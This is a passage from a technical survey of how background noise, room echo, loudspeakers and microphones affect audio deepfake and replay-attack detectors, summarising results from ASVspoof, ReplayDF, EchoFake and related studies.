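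The same study gives some evidence against masking as a general explanation. Ge and colleagues compared fake speech over a genuine background sound with fake speech over a synthetic one. If genuine sounds hid the traces of synthesis in speech, the first kind should have been much harder to detect. The EERs differed by less than 1.5 percentage points when the fake speech came from sources that the detectors had trained on. But the detectors had also trained on such mixtures, and the study didn't compare the mixtures with speech alone or vary the SNR. The result shows that a detector can learn to find these traces under other sounds, at least when the traces are familiar.

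### Everyday noise from 35 to −5 dB

In *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025) tested how detection changes with the noise level. They added domestic, office, outdoor and transport noise from a Microsoft dataset to real and fake speech from ASVspoof 2021's deepfake collection, at signal-to-noise ratios from 35 dB down to −5 dB in steps of 5 dB.

The detectors used three speech encoders, WavLM, Wav2Vec2 and MMS, which are large neural networks that have learned general patterns in speech from unlabelled recordings. Each encoder turned a two-second clip into a list of numbers, and a small classifier used the list to decide whether the speech was real. In the "frozen" version, only the classifier trained on the deepfake data. In the fine-tuned version, the classifier trained alone for three passes through the data, then together with the encoder for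 five more.

During training, the software added noise to each clip with a probability of one half, choosing the noise and the SNR at random. Speech researchers call this noise augmentation or multi-condition training. Because real and fake clips both appear with many noises, the noise no longer helps to predict the label, and the network has to rely on other features.

All the encoders did well on clean speech. The frozen versions did much worse in heavy noise, especially at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 dB and below. Fine-tuning reduced the equal error rate by about 10 to 15 percentage points between 10 and 0 dB. WavLM was the most robust encoder before and after fine-tuning.

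This improvement may not all come from the added noise. Sen and colleagues describe a single noisy training procedure and don't say that the frozen versions were trained without it, so the comparison may mostly measure the benefit of fine-tuning the encoder. The gains were small in nearly clean speech, which suggests that the encoders learned something specific to noise, but there was also less room for improvement there. The best comparison would be a fine-tuned encoder that was never trained on added noise. The researchers did vary the proportion of noisy clips and found that a moderate one worked best, since a network trained mostly on clean or mostly on noisy speech becomes too specialised.

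The training and test noises also came from the same Microsoft collection, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the detectors handle unfamiliar noises. The researchers calculated a separate EER at each SNR, so the results don't show how many errors a detector would make at one fixed threshold.

### When noisy live speech looks fake

In a second experiment, which gives a better idea of who those errors would harm, Sen and colleagues trained the detectors to sort clips into four classes: real and clean, real and noisy, fake and clean, and fake and noisy. A detector can therefore identify the noise correctly but misjudge whether the voice is real, or the reverse.

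The frozen detectors often classified noisy real speech as noisy fake speech. The researchers conclude that noise hides the traces of synthesis and also creates similar distortions. For a bank, this would mean rejecting genuine customers who call from noisy places, which raises BPCER.

Fine-tuning improved the macro-F1 score on this task by 15 to 20 points on average. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and F1 combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. Labelling the noise explicitly also reduced the confusion between real and fake noisy speech, but didn't remove it.

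Several other studies found that detectors tolerate noise fairly well. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2025) tested ten detectors with hiss, environmental noise and music at 5 to 40 dB. Most performed well except near 5 dB, and compression and changes of pitch or speed impaired them more than noise did. A detector in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) lost little accuracy with noise at 15 to 40 dB, but re-recording the same speech through a loudspeaker reduced its accuracy considerably.

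*XMAD-Bench* (2025) reports that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected a Whisper-based detector trained on clean speech, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did not. For speech with a power of 0.01, these noise levels would give signal-to-noise ratios of 0 dB and 20 dB, respectively.

The difficulty of the original task may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used WaveFake, in which six vocoders imitate one speaker, and their best detectors had an EER of 0.04% on clean speech. If scores follow bell curves, noise that reduces the distance between real and fake scores by a third would raise that EER to only 1.3%. The same reduction would raise an EER of 5% to nearly 14%. A detector can therefore seem robust to noise because the real and fake clean speech in its dataset was easy to tell apart.

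### Why the colour of noise matters

SNR gives the total power of the noise but not how that power is distributed over frequencies, which engineers call the noise's colour. White noise has equal power in every hertz and sounds like a hiss. Power per hertz falls as 1/f in pink noise, where f is the frequency, and as 1/f² in brown noise, which is therefore mostly a low rumble.

Consider speech with 1% of its power above 4 kHz, mixed with noise at 20 dB. If the noise extends from 20 Hz to 8 kHz, the high frequencies fare very differently:

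| Noise | Share of noise power above 4 kHz | SNR above 4 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 3 dB |
| Pink | 12% | 9 dB |
| Brown | 0.3% | 26 dB |

White noise would nearly drown a trace of synthesis at 6 kHz, while brown noise would leave it almost untouched.

Tamiazzo, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction*, tested all three colours. Their detector predicts each sample of a recording from a weighted sum of the previous 30, choosing the weights that give the smallest error. A small neural network then looks for differences between the weights for real and fake speech. The researchers first tested a version trained on clean speech, then retrained it with noise. These are the EERs at 20 dB on three datasets:

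| Dataset and training | No noise | White | Pink | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, clean | 5.97% | 63.51% | 11.85% | 11.87% |
| ASVspoof 2019, with noise | – | 9.02% | 9.10% | 8.19% |
| DiffSSD, clean | 2.95% | 45.44% | 6.58% | 6.66% |
| DiffSSD, with noise | – | 3.93% | 4.38% | 3.93% |
| FakeOrReal, clean | 0.56% | 52.89% | 46.40% | 46.98% |
| FakeOrReal, with noise | – | 13.55% | 13.91% | 20.28% |

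On ASVspoof 2019 and DiffSSD, pink and brown noise roughly doubled the EER, but white noise of the same power left the detector close to guessing or worse. An EER above 50% means the detector tends to score fake speech as more genuine than real speech. On ASVspoof 2019, the EER with white noise fell from 63.51% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB to 42.18% at 5 dB, where the noise is louder. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the drop doesn't mean the detector recovered in louder noise.

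High frequencies can't fully explain this, because pink noise has far more high-frequency power than brown noise but had almost the same effect. The method of prediction probably matters too. Each sample of white noise is independent of the one before, so adding it makes a recording harder to predict and pulls the weights towards zero. Pink and brown noise change more slowly and remain partly predictable.

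The detector also relies heavily on pauses, where there is no speech to cover the noise. When Tamiazzo and colleagues removed the silent parts and retrained it, its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose to 29.91%. Even at an SNR of 20 dB, the added noise may be much louder in a pause than the faint room sound that the detector uses.

For reasons that aren't clear, noise colour made much less difference on FakeOrReal, where all three noises, not just white noise, pushed the EER to around 50%, about the level of guessing. Retraining also helped less there, leaving EERs of 14% to 20% for a detector that had made almost no errors on clean speech.

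Hanilçi and colleagues had found a similar effect of noise colour with more realistic sounds. At 20 dB, the EER of their phase detector was 37.64% with white noise, 5.26% with babble (many people talking at once) and 0.74% with car noise. For four of the eight feature sets, white noise at 20 dB caused more errors than car noise at 0 dB, which has 100 times the power. The other four had more errors with the louder car noise, so no single ranking of noises applies to every detector.

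A result for "noise at 20 dB" therefore means little without the type of noise. Training a detector on one colour of noise may not prepare it for another. Tamiazzo and colleagues' retraining results don't test this, because they retrained the detector on the same kinds of degradation they tested it on.

### What artificial mixing leaves out

The Lombard effect is the unconscious change in vocal effort that helps a speaker to be understood over background sound. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Mandarin Lombard Flavor Classification*, found four distinct categories of Mandarin speech as the surrounding noise rose from 30 to 80 decibels. Adding café noise to a recording of a calm voice therefore doesn't reproduce the way a person would speak in a café.

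Results from related fields suggest that this matters. *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) reports that tests with artificially mixed speech overestimated how well audio-only systems recognised real Lombard speech at SNRs above −3 dB and underestimated it at lower SNRs. In *Effects of Lombard Reflex on the Performance of Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement* (2018), training on Lombard speech improved systems that clean up noisy speech by the equivalent of up to 5 dB, though the gain was smaller for speakers who weren't in the training data.

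Neither study tested deepfake detectors. A detector trained on calm voices might reject a raised voice as unnatural, or it might work better because raised voices are louder. A voice that an attacker synthesises from calm recordings won't adjust to noise in the room unless the software imitates that adjustment.

Real noise also changes from moment to moment. Suppose a ten-second recording has an average SNR of 10 dB, but all the noise comes from a motorcycle that passes in one second. The SNR during that second is 0 dB, and the other nine seconds are clean. A detector could rely on those nine seconds, whereas a constant hum would leave no clean speech. Sen and colleagues occasionally added two noises at once to make the background less steady, but their clips lasted only two seconds by default. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *LENS-DF*, instead generated longer noisy recordings with several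 speakers. Detectors trained on these recordings consistently did better than conventionally trained ones.

Phones and calling apps try to remove background noise. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and fake speech through Zoom, WeChat and five other services, which suppress noise and echo, compress the sound and sometimes lose parts of it. A detector trained on the original files had an EER of 5.42% on other original files, but 13.79% on average after transmission.

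The test included noises that were absent from training. Xue and colleagues' best detector, which had learned to represent each speech sound similarly before and after transmission, had these EERs, averaged over original and transmitted speech:

| Clean | Office | Coffee shop | Echo | Rain | Footsteps | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.88% | 10.95% | 9.30% | 13.40% | 13.09% | 9.57% | 9.53% |

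Every type of noise more than doubled the equal error rate (EER), so good results on clean calls don't carry over to noisy ones. But the averages don't show how much of the increase came from noise suppression. The researchers mixed the noise in digitally and fed the files to the services through a virtual audio device, so the tests included neither a phone microphone nor Lombard speech, the change in people's voices when they talk over noise.

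Removing noise can make detection harder. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) found that detectors often did worse on denoised speech than on noisy speech, and that one fine-tuned detector's EER rose to 32.4% after denoising. The denoising software may have removed traces of synthesis along with the noise. *AUDDT* (2025) warns that denoising could also leave artefacts that make a sensitive detector reject live people.

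Li and colleagues found that running noisy recordings through Adobe's speech enhancement tool before detection improved accuracy considerably. Hanilçi and colleagues had little success with older denoising methods, which left artefacts of their own. The effect depends on both the denoiser and the detector, so a bank would need to test its detector with the processing that its customers' phones and calling apps apply.

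### Speech recorded in real places

Tests on speech recorded in noisy places are rare. One of the closest is the 2026 AT-ADD competition (Xie, Cheng et al., 2026). Its genuine test speech includes existing datasets and recordings the organisers made with smart glasses, phones and in-car systems. Teams had to choose their thresholds using only the training and development data, so the results can show a shift in scores that an EER would not show.

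The top five detectors performed worst on genuine speech from the organisers' own recordings and from 3D-Speaker, a dataset recorded with several devices at different distances. On 3D-Speaker, they wrongly rejected between 20% and 83% of genuine samples (BPCER). They did much better on the other four sources of genuine speech. The winning system had an overall macro-F1 of 90.71%, so a detector can score well overall and still reject many live people in particular conditions.

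The detector with the 83% BPCER was trained with added echo and compression but not background noise, while the one with the 20% BPCER was trained with noise. The two detectors also used different networks, and noise was only one of several differences between 3D-Speaker and the other datasets. The organisers had also changed the volume, speed or sampling rate of about a fifth of the genuine test clips. Xie and colleagues recommend that future tests label the acoustic conditions, which would let researchers compare quiet and noisy recordings from the same device.

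Comparing the same people in quiet and in noise would be better still, and the MAVS recordings with and without a fan would allow this.

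## Rooms, loudspeakers and re-recorded speech

Rooms, loudspeakers and microphones change the sound that passes through them, and a replayed voice passes through more of them than a live one. These extra steps leave traces that replay detectors use, but they can also hide the traces that synthetic-speech detectors rely on.

### How a room changes a voice

When someone claps in a tiled bathroom, a microphone picks up the direct sound and then thousands of reflections from the walls, floor and ceiling. A room impulse response is what the microphone would record if the sound were a very short click. Researchers often play a tone that sweeps through all the frequencies and calculate the response from the recording, so the result also includes the effects of their loudspeaker and microphone.

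Each sample of a speech recording acts like a small click with its own train of echoes. The microphone receives the sum of all these overlapping trains:

y[n] = h[0] × s[n] + h[1] × s[n−1] + h[2] × s[n−2] + …

The recorded signal is the convolution of the speech s with the impulse response h, written y[n] = (s ∗ h)[n], where n is the position in the recording. The change this makes to the speech is called convolutional distortion.

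Suppose a wall returns a single echo 10 milliseconds after the direct sound, at half its amplitude. With 16,000 samples per second, the delay is 160 samples, so

y[n] = s[n] + 0.5 × s[n−160]

An echo that arrives 10 milliseconds late at half the original amplitude strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. A 100 Hz wave repeats every 10 milliseconds, so its echo arrives in step and raises the amplitude to 1.5 times the original. At 150 Hz, the echo arrives one and a half cycles late and halves the amplitude. The pattern repeats every 100 Hz. Convolution therefore multiplies the speech at each frequency by a factor that depends on the room, whereas noise adds a signal unrelated to the speech.

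Speaking louder improves the signal-to-noise ratio, but it makes the echoes louder by the same amount. Noise continues through a pause in speech, while echo dies away. A room's reverberation time, or T60, is how long sound takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its original power. In a room with a T60 of 0.6 seconds, the sound has fallen by only 10 dB after a tenth of a second, so the end of one syllable runs into the next.

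### The path of a replayed recording

A replayed voice reaches the system in four steps:

1. The attacker's microphone records the victim, along with the echo and noise of the first room.
2. A loudspeaker plays the recording, weakening some frequencies and adding distortion.
3. The second room, where the system is, adds its own echo.
4. The system's microphone records the result, along with any noise in the second room.

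Live speech goes through only the last two. If r is the response of the system's room, m that of its microphone, ℓ that of the loudspeaker and n the noise, and the subscript a marks the attacker's recording, then

live: y = s ∗ r ∗ m + n

replay: y = (s ∗ rₐ ∗ mₐ + nₐ) ∗ ℓ ∗ r ∗ m + n

The order of convolutions doesn't affect the result, so a detector can't separate the two rooms in a replay. It can only test whether the total response looks like that of live speech. Live speech in a very echoey room, far from a poor microphone, could therefore resemble a replay.

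Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASV spoof 2019*, measured how loudspeakers alter sound. They tested phones, tablets, laptops, headphones and larger loudspeakers at low and high volume, 40 combinations in all. The lowest frequency a device reproduced well ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 kHz. Loudspeakers also add faint tones at multiples of the original frequency, so a 300 Hz tone produces others at 600 Hz, 900 Hz and so on, with more of them at high volume. A single impulse response can't describe these extra tones, so the researchers used five for each device, one for the original frequencies and four for the added ones.

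Echo can also make replays easier to detect. If the attacker records the victim in the same room as the system, the replayed voice picks up that room's echo twice. If we ignore the direct sound and assume the echo's energy decays exponentially, the second pass through the room raises the average echo delay from 43 to 87 milliseconds when the T60 is 0.6 seconds. When the T60 is 0.1 seconds, the delay rises only from 7 to 14 milliseconds, a much smaller difference for a detector to find. In tests with simulated rooms, Wang and colleagues found lower detection errors in more echoey rooms, although speaker recognition got worse.

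### ASVspoof 2017 and 2019

The ASVspoof competitions have alternated between real and simulated replays. *The ASVspoof 2017 challenge* (Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2017) used real recordings from highly varied rooms and devices. The replays raised a speaker recogniser's equal error rate (EER) from 1.76% to 31.46%. The organisers' baseline detector had an EER of 24.77% at telling replays from genuine speech, and 20 of the 49 teams did better.

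Varied recordings make a demanding test, but when the room, microphone and loudspeaker all change at once, it is hard to tell which caused an error. Later research also found flaws in the 2017 data that helped detectors predict the label.

For 2019, the organisers therefore simulated the replays. Wang and colleagues took English sentences recorded in a chamber with very little echo and convolved them with computed room responses. They used three ranges each of room size, reverberation time and distance between talker and system, which gave 27 kinds of environment. Each environment had nine kinds of attack, combining three ranges of distance between the attacker's microphone and the talker with three grades of loudspeaker, including a hypothetical perfect one. The test data used the same ranges as the training data but different rooms and loudspeakers. The simulation left out background noise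 and the effects of the attacker's microphone.

A simulation like this lets researchers change one factor at a time. The baseline detectors made more errors when the attacker had recorded from close by or used a better loudspeaker, and the loudspeaker had a much larger effect than the distance.

In *ASVspoof 2019*, Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that 32 of the 50 teams in the competition beat the better baseline, whose EER was 11.04%, and that the winner's EER was 0.39%. The organisers also hid some real replays, recorded in three rooms with 26 speakers, in the test set and did not count them in the ranking. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) give the results on these replays for the top five teams and the two baselines, which used the CQCC and LFCC features described earlier for MAVS.

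| Detector | EER, simulated replays | EER, real replays |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| 2nd place | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| 3rd place | 0.59% | 33.66% |
| 4th place | 0.66% | 32.04% |
| 5th place | 0.77% | 31.67% |
| CQCC baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| LFCC baseline | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The CQCC baseline made about 28 times as many errors as the winner on simulated replays but fewer than half as many on real ones, so a team choosing between them by simulated results would have chosen the one that did worse on real replays. CQCC also did better than LFCC on the real replays in MAVS.

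Because these are EERs, an outdated threshold can't explain the increase. Nautsch and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned details of the simulation, or that they performed poorly with background noise, which the simulated recordings lacked. They favour noise because results on real replays from quieter rooms were closer to those on simulated replays. But quiet and noisy rooms may differ in other ways, and three rooms are too few to establish that noise was the cause.

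### ASVspoof 2021: nine real rooms

*ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the organisers' evaluation plan for the next competition, specified the simulated 2019 replays as training data and stated that most of the test replays would be real, with low levels of background noise.

*ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings made in nine rooms, with three models of microphone at each of six positions between 0.5 and 2 metres from the talker, for a total of 162 combinations. All 18 microphones in a room recorded at the same time, so comparisons between microphones use the same sounds, as they do in BANCA.

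The talker, however, was a high-quality loudspeaker playing recorded sentences, so even the "genuine" speech in this test came from a loudspeaker. The genuine speech in the 2019 training data had no loudspeaker effects. A detector that had learned to reject any trace of a loudspeaker would have rejected some of the genuine test speech and performed worse than it would have with human talkers. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists recordings of human talkers among the improvements still to make.

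The winning detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 24.25%, compared with 38.07% for the best baseline. The two neural-network baselines had EERs of 44.77% and 48.60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The winner's EER is similar to the 2017 baseline's 24.77%, but this doesn't show a lack of progress because the data are too different. The 2017 teams could train on real replays.

The errors seem to come mainly from the switch from simulated to real recordings, not from any particular room. In the first weeks of the competition, teams could check their scores on a sample of the test data that left out one of the rooms, one of the attacker's recording rooms and one loudspeaker. The winner's EER on that sample was 23.60%, almost the same as in the final test. Judging by the organisers' counts, nearly three-quarters of the replays in the final test used at least one condition missing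 from the sample, so the new rooms and loudspeaker seem to have added few errors.

The winning team added more simulated rooms to its training data. Its detector also averaged the sound spectrum over each recording. If the response is short, then at each frequency

log |Y| = log |S| + log |H|

where S is the speech, H the combined response of the room and equipment, and Y the recording. S changes from one moment to the next and H doesn't, so averaging smooths out the words and leaves the effect of the room and equipment easier to see.

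The gaps before, between and after words also helped detection. On recordings made half a metre from the microphone, the CQCC baseline's EER rose from 30.02% to 36.65% when the organisers cut out everything except speech. Cutting only the pauses between words, or only the silence at the two ends, made much less difference. Liu and colleagues accept the content of these gaps, including the room's echo and noise, as a legitimate clue.

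### Equipment and distance in the 2021 test

The organisers report these results as a minimum tandem detection cost, which combines the detector's errors with those of a speaker recogniser. A cost of 1 means the detector is no better than accepting or rejecting everything. A perfect detector would have a cost of about 0.13, because the recogniser would still make mistakes. As with the EER, the organisers pick the best threshold after seeing the scores.

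Here are the winning detector's costs on real recordings, with both the talker and the attacker's loudspeaker half a metre from the system:

| Condition | Cost | Cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's microphone to talker | 1.5 m: 0.447 | 1 m: 0.606 | 0.5 m: 0.765 |
| Attacker's microphone quality | Low: 0.498 | Medium: 0.684 | High: 0.655 |
| Attacker's loudspeaker quality | Low: 0.535 | Medium: 0.667 | High: 0.636 |
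| System's microphone quality | Low: 0.656 | Medium: 0.450 | High: 0.402 |

Attacks using low-quality equipment were the easiest to detect, as in the 2019 simulation. For this detector, however, high-quality attacks were slightly easier to detect than medium-quality ones. Attacks recorded farther from the talker were also easier to detect, since they contain more echo from the room where the speech was first recorded.

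Each room had only one attack loudspeaker, so a difference between loudspeakers may partly be a difference between rooms. The comparison of the system's microphones is more reliable, because every room had all three. It may also be the most useful comparison for a bank or an employer with a voice-controlled door, because the system's microphone is the only equipment in the table that they can choose.

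The cost for all three system microphones together was 0.614, well above the average of the three separate costs, 0.503. A shift in scores from one microphone to another could explain this gap, as a shift between sessions could for a pooled EER. The cost also depends on how well the speaker recogniser performs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When a simulation is harder than a real room

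The 2021 organisers also hid simulated replays in the test. They generated these from impulse responses and background noise measured in the same nine rooms with the same microphones. Most detectors did worse on them than on real replays, despite having been trained on simulated ones, and four of the top ten had detection costs above 0.99.

The winner's cost rose from 0.614 on the real recordings to 0.773 on the simulated ones. Among the top five teams, the three that added simulated rooms or impulse responses to their training had costs between 0.66 and 0.78 on the simulated recordings, while the other two had costs above 0.99.

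Liu and colleagues suggest that measured responses are imperfect and may lose traces that distinguish a real replay from genuine speech. They caution against using simulated tests to estimate errors in real rooms. The two hidden tests strongly support this warning, because the simulation made detectors look far too good in 2019 and too bad in 2021. A correction factor wouldn't help if the direction of the error can change.

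### ReplayDF: playing deepfakes through a loudspeaker

The ASVspoof replay tasks replayed only human voices, but an attacker could also play a synthesised voice to the system. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* introduces the ReplayDF dataset to measure how replaying speech affects deepfake detectors. The dataset contains 132.5 hours of human and synthetic speech in six languages, re-recorded through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The synthetic speech came from four speech synthesisers.

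The detector here classifies voices as synthetic or human, so a re-recording of a human voice still counts as genuine, although it would be an attack in the ASVspoof tasks.

The researchers first tested six publicly available detectors on the original files and on the re-recordings.

| Detector | EER, original | EER, re-recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Raw PC-DARTS | 32.1% | 43.9% |
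| RawNet2 | 25.9% | 43.1% |
| RawGAT-ST | 19.8% | 40.2% |
| TCM-ADD | 13.3% | 37.3% |
| W2V2-AASIST | 10.6% | 24.8% |

Every detector did worse on the re-recordings, though some were already inaccurate on the original files. The researchers then retrained the best one, W2V2-AASIST, on each of five datasets. The version trained on the ODSS dataset did best, with an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recordings.

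They also trained this version with impulse-response augmentation, convolving the training recordings with impulse responses so that the detector learns to detect attacks despite echo and loudspeaker effects. The EER on re-recorded speech fell to about 11%. The table gives the errors at a fixed threshold, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Error | Original | Re-recorded | Original, augmented training | Re-recorded, augmented training |
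|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speech rejected | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Bark fakes missed | 17.4% | 59.3% | 17.0% | 43.1% |
| VITS fakes missed | 17.8% | 46.6% | 24.3% | 34.2% |
| XTTS v1.1 fakes missed | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.3% | 23.8% |
| XTTS v2 fakes missed | 0.0% | 40.6% | 0.2% | 26.4% |

Almost all the new errors are missed fakes. Without augmentation, the detector missed an average of 9% of the original fakes and 45% of the re-recorded ones. Its rejections of human speech barely changed, so a bank that monitored only complaints from genuine customers would not notice the problem.

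The 18.2% EER understates the loss of security because it is calculated at a threshold raised to suit re-recorded speech. At the old threshold, the detector missed more than twice that share of fakes. Raising the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also reject about 18% of re-recorded human speech. A new threshold can't fully fix the problem because the scores of fakes have moved closer to those of human speech.

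This pattern depends on the training data. Versions trained on some older datasets, such as ASVspoof 2019, tended to classify all the re-recorded speech as fake, including the human voices. The researchers think these versions had learned to treat poor sound quality as a sign of a fake.

### What impulse-response training can and can't fix

Even with augmentation, the detector missed 32% of re-recorded fakes on average. The miss rate may be higher in practice, because the impulse responses came from the same 109 set-ups as the test recordings. A bank can't measure the response of an attacker's equipment in advance, so a fairer test would keep some set-ups out of training.

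Part of the remaining error may come from effects that an ordinary impulse response leaves out, such as loudspeaker distortion and noise. Some traces may also be lost permanently, since training cannot help a detector find a clue at a frequency the loudspeaker barely reproduces.

Augmentation also has to match the test conditions. Liu and colleagues added reverberation to the training data of a synthetic-speech detector. The test recordings had been sent through phone systems or compressed for storage, but not replayed in a room. The added reverberation did not help, as the EER rose from 12.08% to 12.43% on the phone recordings and from 18.05% to 18.87% on the compressed ones.

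### Why added noise had little effect in the same study

To test whether noise alone could explain its results, ReplayDF added white, Gaussian or pink noise to the original files at random signal-to-noise ratios between 15 and 40 dB. Detection of the four kinds of fake changed by between −2.3 and +3.1 percentage points, and detection of human speech didn't change.

This is compatible with the failures that Sen and colleagues found in heavy noise, mostly at 5 dB and below. The noise has 32% of the power of the speech at 5 dB, but only about 3% at 15 dB and less than 0.2% at 27.5 dB, the middle of the range in this test. So W2V2-AASIST could tolerate all the noise in this test and still fail in a busy street.

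White noise at 20 dB left the linear-prediction detector of Tamiazzo and colleagues close to guessing, so the ReplayDF result doesn't establish 15 dB as a safe level for detectors in general. The ReplayDF test also doesn't show how noisy the actual re-recordings were, but it does rule out mild, steady noise as the main cause of the damage. The partial recovery after training with impulse responses is more direct evidence that convolution causes much of it.

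The detector also tended to miss more fakes on set-ups with poorer sound. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.42 with listeners' ratings of the set-ups and 0.51 with PESQ, an automatic measure of sound quality. Squaring these gives 18% and 26%, so sound quality accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between set-ups.

In ASVspoof 2021, by contrast, attacks made with the lowest-quality equipment were the easiest to detect. The two results are compatible because poor equipment leaves strong traces of replay, which help a replay detector, but can damage the traces of synthesis that a deepfake detector relies on. A service that has to stop both kinds of attack therefore can't assume that a detector for one will detect the other.

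### EchoFake: four kinds of recording

*EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) combines the two tasks in one dataset of 81,890 recordings from more than 13,000 speakers. The recordings are divided into human speech, replayed human speech, synthetic speech and replayed synthetic speech. Eleven synthesisers produced the synthetic speech. When a detector only has to decide between genuine and fake, everything except the original human speech counts as fake.

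| Recording | ASVspoof replay tasks | ReplayDF | EchoFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speech, not replayed | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Human speech, replayed | Attack | Genuine | Attack |
| Synthetic speech, not replayed | Not included | Attack | Attack |
| Synthetic speech, replayed | Not included | Attack | Attack |

(In the 2021 replay task, the "not replayed" human speech came from the loudspeaker that stood in for the talker.)

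For training, Zhang and colleagues used two playback devices, two recording devices, two rooms and two distances, in all 16 combinations. Their closed test set used the same conditions, speakers and synthesisers. Their open test set had new speakers, synthesisers, devices, distance and room, with four replay conditions in all. These all changed at once, so the open test can't show how much any one change mattered.

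The researchers trained three detectors. On the closed set, the EERs were 3.95% for RawNet2, 0.46% for AASIST and 0.27% for one based on Wav2Vec2. On the open set, they were 21.13%, 14.88% and 11.86%. Errors on the open set differed greatly between the four kinds of recording:

| Detector | Human speech rejected | Replayed human speech missed | Synthetic speech missed | Replayed synthetic speech missed |
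|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 21.1% | 34.1% | 5.7% | 23.6% |
| AASIST | 14.9% | 33.1% | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 11.8% | 32.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

Although the Wav2Vec2 detector had an EER of 11.86%, it missed nearly a third of replayed human speech, which contains no traces of synthesis. On the closed set, all three detectors caught at least 99.8% of these replays. They may have learned to recognise the two playback and two recording devices used in both training and testing, rather than replays in general. MAVS has a similar weakness because all its replays went through one phone.

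The Wav2Vec2 detector caught 97% of replayed synthetic speech. The apparent conflict with the ReplayDF results arises because this detector was trained on real replays and could use either the replay or the synthesis as evidence of an attack, whereas only the synthesis counted in ReplayDF.

Detectors trained on three older datasets had an average EER of 48% on EchoFake's open test, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is also partly due to the labels, because the detectors had not been trained to treat a replayed human voice as fake.

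Zhang and colleagues also conclude that training on EchoFake gives the best results across datasets. It gave each of the three detectors its lowest average EER, but that average includes EchoFake's own open test. On the other five test sets, the Wav2Vec2 detector did better when trained on ASVspoof 2019's synthetic speech. Its EER on In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings from the internet, was 11.20% with that training and 16.66% with EchoFake.

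### Training with and without replays

A better test of the value of replayed speech is to remove only that speech from the training set. Zhang and colleagues did this, and cut the full training set to the same size so that the amount of data wouldn't affect the comparison. The table shows how much the average EER changed without the replays.

| Detector | Five older test sets | Same five plus EchoFake's open test |
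|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | −0.03 points | +1.54 points |
| AASIST | +1.67 points | +5.26 points |
| Wav2Vec2 | +4.07 points | +6.22 points |

Training on replays therefore did almost no harm to performance on the older test sets, where it helped two of the detectors. If these are plain averages, removing the replays raised the EER on EchoFake's open test alone by about 9 points for RawNet2, 23 for AASIST and 17 for Wav2Vec2.

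Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a detector that was never trained on replays hasn't learned to classify a replayed human voice as fake, however well it handles echo. Testing whether training on replays also makes synthetic speech easier to detect through a loudspeaker would require results for replayed synthetic speech alone, which Zhang and colleagues don't give for this comparison.

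## Microphones and sensors not used in training

Every microphone and camera alters what it records, and most detectors are trained on recordings from only a few devices. A phone not used in training can therefore change a detector's scores even in a quiet, well-lit room. With the voice dataset ReMASC, researchers can compare the effect of a new device with that of a new place, because four devices recorded the same sounds in each of four places.

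### What a microphone or camera adds

A microphone's frequency response is how strongly it registers each frequency. Ideally it would register them all equally, but *Mobile Device Identification via Sensor Fingerprinting* (2014) explains that real microphones exaggerate some frequencies and weaken others. Units of the same model also vary, typically by up to 2 dB above or below the manufacturer's specification. Two units at opposite ends of that range would differ by 4 dB at a given frequency, so one would register about 2.5 times as much power as the other.

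Differences like these can be enough to identify a single phone. In *Fingerprinting Smart Devices Through Embedded Acoustic Components* (2014), software told apart 15 handsets of one Motorola model from recordings of speech, with an F1 score of 98.8%. For *POLIPHONE* (2024), Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues played the same sounds to 20 phone models in a room without echo, so that any differences between the recordings would come from the phones. One identification method they review uses only the parts of a recording without speech, and replay and deepfake detectors also rely on those parts.

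A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, which is 8 kHz at 16,000 samples per second and about 22 kHz at 44,100. A detector that relies on a clue at 10 kHz won't find it in a recording sampled at 16 kHz, and converting the file to a higher rate won't bring it back. Bit depth is the number of binary digits used for each sample. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 levels of sound pressure, and 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion. A microphone's own electrical noise usually hides the finest levels, so bit depth probably matters less than the other properties.

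Smart speakers often have an array of several microphones, and the spacing between them also affects the recording. A voice from one side reaches the nearer microphone first. If two microphones are d metres apart and the voice comes from an angle θ away from straight ahead, then

delay = d × sin θ ÷ c

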